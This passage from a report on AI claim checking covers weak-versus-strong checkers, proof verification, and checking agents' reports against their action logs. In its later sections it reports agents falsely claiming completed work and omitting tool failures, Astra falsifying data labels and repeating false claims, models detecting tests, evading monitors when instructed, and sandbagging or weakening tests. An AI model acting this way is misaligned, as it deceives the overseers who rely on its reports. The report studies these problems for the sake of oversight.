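The extra training more than halved the gap on Hover, but ClearCheck was still 9 points behind o1 on CoverBench. ClearCheck also needed a strong model, a Llama with 405 billion parameters, to write its training claims and reasoning, so it may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

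Wrong labels in a test set can hide such a gap. MiniCheck at first scored slightly higher than o1 prompted without examples, 73.4 to 72.7. After Seo and colleagues corrected or removed about 16 percent of the test claims, o1 led 85.4 to 81.2. Language models had selected which labels people should inspect, so wrong labels that matched the models' answers probably remained.

Specialised training doesn't always carry over to new data. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of MiniCheck trained on financial claims that performed nearly as well as GPT-4o on its own dataset. On a separate dataset, its accuracy was only 62.6 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for the original MiniCheck.

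Developers can also train a small model to search. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to 2 points for the right label, up to 1 for selecting the right evidence and 1 for following the format. The model got no label points for a correct "supported" or "refuted" unless it had found more than half of the evidence. If a claim needed two passages, a model that guessed the right label and followed the format got 1.5 points if it had found only one passage, and 4 if it had found both.

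The trained models often beat larger ones, which also tended to avoid the label "not enough information". However, He and colleagues kept only the claims that GPT-4o had judged completely correctly, about 70 percent of the total, so their tests don't measure how well a small checker handles claims too hard for GPT-4o.

#### Splitting the work between a strong and a cheap model

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It compared GPT-5.5 with Jev, a cheap model that returns the probability that a statement is true of a document. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing would score 50. Only the second and third rows use the same comments.

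| Task | Jev | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Check one premise that a person had written out | 83.8 | 81.2 |
| Check a whole comment | 49.9 | 63.2 |
| Check a comment after GPT-5.5 had split it into premises | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Judge whether a human reviewer gave enough evidence | 57.7 | 71.3 |

Review comments often imply a claim without stating it. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper tests only one. Jev did no better than guessing on such comments, but it matched GPT-5.5 once GPT-5.5 had rewritten them as explicit premises. GPT-5.5 did this without reading the paper, so using both models cost about half as much as having GPT-5.5 check each whole comment.

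This supports the argument for weak checkers, but only for explicit factual claims. Jev was nearly 14 points behind at judging whether a reviewer had given enough evidence. And 63 is a poor score, so the cheap model matched the strong one partly because the strong one did badly.

The choice of cheap model also mattered. MiniCheck's score fell from 59.5 when it checked whole comments to 54.0 when it checked individual premises, because it rejected many correct premises and each comment received the score of its lowest-scoring premise.

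#### Varying the capability gap

None of these studies directly varies the gap between checker and generator. They test different checkers on the same claims, which shows what happens as the checker gets weaker but not as the generator gets stronger. Kim and colleagues paired many judges with many generators, but those judges had no evidence to read. Song and colleagues' main test included AI-written comments, but only 30 of those contained errors.

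A stronger generator may make errors that are harder to catch. Suppose one model gets 10 percent of its claims wrong and the checker catches 90 percent of those errors. A stronger model gets only 2 percent wrong, but the checker catches just 60 percent of them. Out of 1,000 claims from each model, the checker would accept 10 false claims from the first and 8 from the second. The stronger model would make one-fifth as many errors, but people relying on the accepted claims would benefit little.

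A direct test would pair each of several generators with each of several checkers, give all the checkers the same search tool, and count how many of each generator's own errors each checker accepts. It should include claims that require expert reading, because even DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, was much more accurate with a stronger model.

### What search cannot settle

Some outputs have no published evidence for a judge to read, and in others the problem isn't a false claim.

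| Output | Example | What someone could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| New results | A proof that nobody has published | Each step of the proof |
| Private facts | "Your landlord never replied to you" | The user's own records, with permission |
| Forecasts | "The bill has a 70 percent chance of passing" | How often the model's earlier 70 percent forecasts came true |
| Value judgements | "This concern is too minor to delay publication" | The facts behind the judgement |
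| Omissions | A medical summary that leaves out an allergy | Whether each important fact in the records appears in the summary |
| Faulty reasoning | True premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow | The inference itself |
| Harmful but accurate text | Correct instructions for making a poison | Whether the model should have answered at all |

Faulty reasoning is easy to miss when the premises have good sources. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, and a test for it detects 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. An answer might include these figures, each supported by published studies, and still wrongly conclude that someone who tests positive is 90 percent likely to have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, the test would flag 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so the real chance is about 15 percent. The judge may have to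 do this calculation itself, because there may be no page that gives the result.

Value judgements depend partly on facts, but checking the facts doesn't settle them. PremiseCheck found factual errors about as well as GPT-5.5. It fell behind when Song and colleagues also counted unimportant concerns and unreasonable requests as errors, because a comment can be unreasonable even if all its premises are true.

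Accuracy can make harmful text more dangerous. A developer who rewarded a model only for factual precision would reward it more for correct poison recipes than for incorrect ones.

### Claims that need a proof

A minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight could be the length of cable needed to join two towns. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, proved that a computer can always find one in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

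The problem had been open for decades, so a claim checker that received this result before publication would have found pages describing it as unsolved. The checker should have abstained, but a judge that assumed those pages were up to date might have marked a true claim as refuted. Running the algorithm on examples wouldn't have settled it either, because the claim covers every possible network. Someone had to check that each step of the proof followed from the previous ones.

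A search would now find *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026), which cites the theorem as proved and builds on it. For a network with *m* possible links, Zadeh's algorithm needs fewer than 5.824*m* comparisons of link weights, down from an earlier limit of 944*m*. A checker that found both papers could mark the original claim as supported, but it would be relying on people who had checked the proof. It also shouldn't count the papers as fully independent evidence, because Zadeh's algorithm adapts part of the original method.

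#### Formal proof

Software can do some of this checking. In a language such as Lean, authors write a proof so precisely that a program can confirm every step. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithms paper written with help from AI, comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results. Some of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 also had Lean certificates. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet.

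Lean can therefore certify results that no supervisor can follow, which retrieval can't do. But it confirms only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. If that statement defined running time incorrectly, the proof could be valid even though the claim in English was false. A person still has to compare the Lean statement with the English claim.

Few ordinary claims have a useful formal version. Lean can't establish who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry unless someone supplies a premise from the historical record, and a claim checker would still have to verify that premise against retrieved evidence.

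### Checking an agent's report against its log

AI agents also make claims about their own work, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed." The evidence for such claims is the log, a record of every action the agent took and its result.

Suppose the log shows that an agent ran 42 tests, all of which passed. It then changed the code again and wrote its report.

| Claim in the report | Verdict | Reason |
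|---|---|---|
| I ran the tests. | Supported | The log contains the test run |
| The final version passes the tests. | Not enough evidence | The agent changed the code after testing it |
| I checked the documentation. | Refuted | The agent never opened it |

The third verdict relies on something missing from the log. If a complete log doesn't record an action, the action didn't happen, whereas a checker that finds nothing on the web should usually abstain. A log can therefore be better evidence than the web for claims about an agent's actions, as long as it records everything and the agent can't edit it. The log doesn't necessarily show that the work was good, since an agent can make tests pass by weakening them.

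OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for two kinds of misleading report. The first test used coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and counted misleading statements in the model's final response. These included false claims to have completed an action, verified something or had access to a tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra.

In the second test, models received tasks that normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the final message omitted this fact. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra at maximum effort. OpenAI later updated the test and added new results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 77.8 percent and Astra's was 1.6 percent, a nearly 50-fold difference. The size of the improvement therefore seems to depend heavily on the version of the test.

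OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage such behaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

An ordinary claim checker could miss a failure that the agent leaves out of its answer. If the agent's search tool breaks and it answers from memory without saying so, every claim in the answer may still be true. The checker also has to list the failures in the log and look for each one in the answer.

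OpenAI's live monitoring of Astra already covers such logs. The company also used a monitor in a simulation based on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, where the monitor flagged mild misbehaviour in 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mild misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and exaggerating success, but it also covers other problems, so these percentages aren't rates of false reports. The monitor also assigns one category and severity to the agent's whole turn instead of judging each claim.

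Song and colleagues' method might work well for claim-by-claim checks of logs. A strong model could turn an agent's short report into explicit claims without reading the log, and a cheap model could then check each claim against the log. But they tested it only on scientific papers, and logs may be harder because the order of events matters. For example, a checker that found a successful test run but missed a later edit would accept a claim it shouldn't.

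### False claims and lies

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. If a generator had learned in training that Curie shared her 1911 prize with Debierne, repeating the claim would be a mistake. If it had read the Nobel Prize page and made the same claim to mislead the user, it would be lying. The checker gives the same verdict in both cases because the claim and the evidence are the same.

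Whether a model's false claims are honest mistakes or deception makes little difference to a reader who just needs a correct answer, but it matters a great deal to a supervisor. If a model makes honest mistakes, a random sample of its claims gives a fair estimate of how often it is wrong on similar tasks. A deceptive model might tell the truth wherever it expects to be checked, so its test results could look much better than its behaviour elsewhere.

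A log can help by showing what the model had already seen. If three tests failed just before an agent reported that all of them had passed, the agent had the right information, though it may have misread it.

Researchers can also change the conditions and see whether the errors change. Apollo Research, an outside group, gave Astra a research task in a simulated study of AI welfare, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, although the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. This suggests that Astra could label the data correctly, but the warning may have made it more careful. In some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld corrections, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

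Apollo didn't regard the low rate of falsification as strong evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often indicated in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of intent that its actions don't. For example, OpenAI says that a model deliberately doing badly on a test can look the same as one that lacks the ability. But Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Reasoning that contains no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

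### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. This could expose faulty reasoning and omissions, because each side has an incentive to point out what the other got wrong or left out. Opposing AI arguments didn't help the crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study, but those workers were judging single sentences from chatbot answers, so the result may not apply to long arguments or proofs.

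A model can also write a critique that lists the problems with an answer. The critic reads the whole answer, so it can object to a missing fact or a bad inference as well as a false claim. The supervisor then has to decide whether each objection is right. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study mostly judged AI agents' objections correctly.

These methods can be combined with claim checking. Song and colleagues also tried checking all the comments in a review together. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 67.8 when it judged whole comments, and PremiseCheck had 69.0. Averaging their rankings raised the AUROC to 71.5, probably because the methods often disagreed about which comments were most suspicious.

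PremiseCheck was more useful than GPT-5.5 for choosing which review comments a person should read. Among papers whose reviews contained at least one factual error, a person who read the three comments PremiseCheck rated most suspicious for each paper would have found an error for 40 percent of the papers, compared with 29 percent using GPT-5.5's top three. PremiseCheck also identified the premise that seemed false, so the person could check it without rereading the whole paper.
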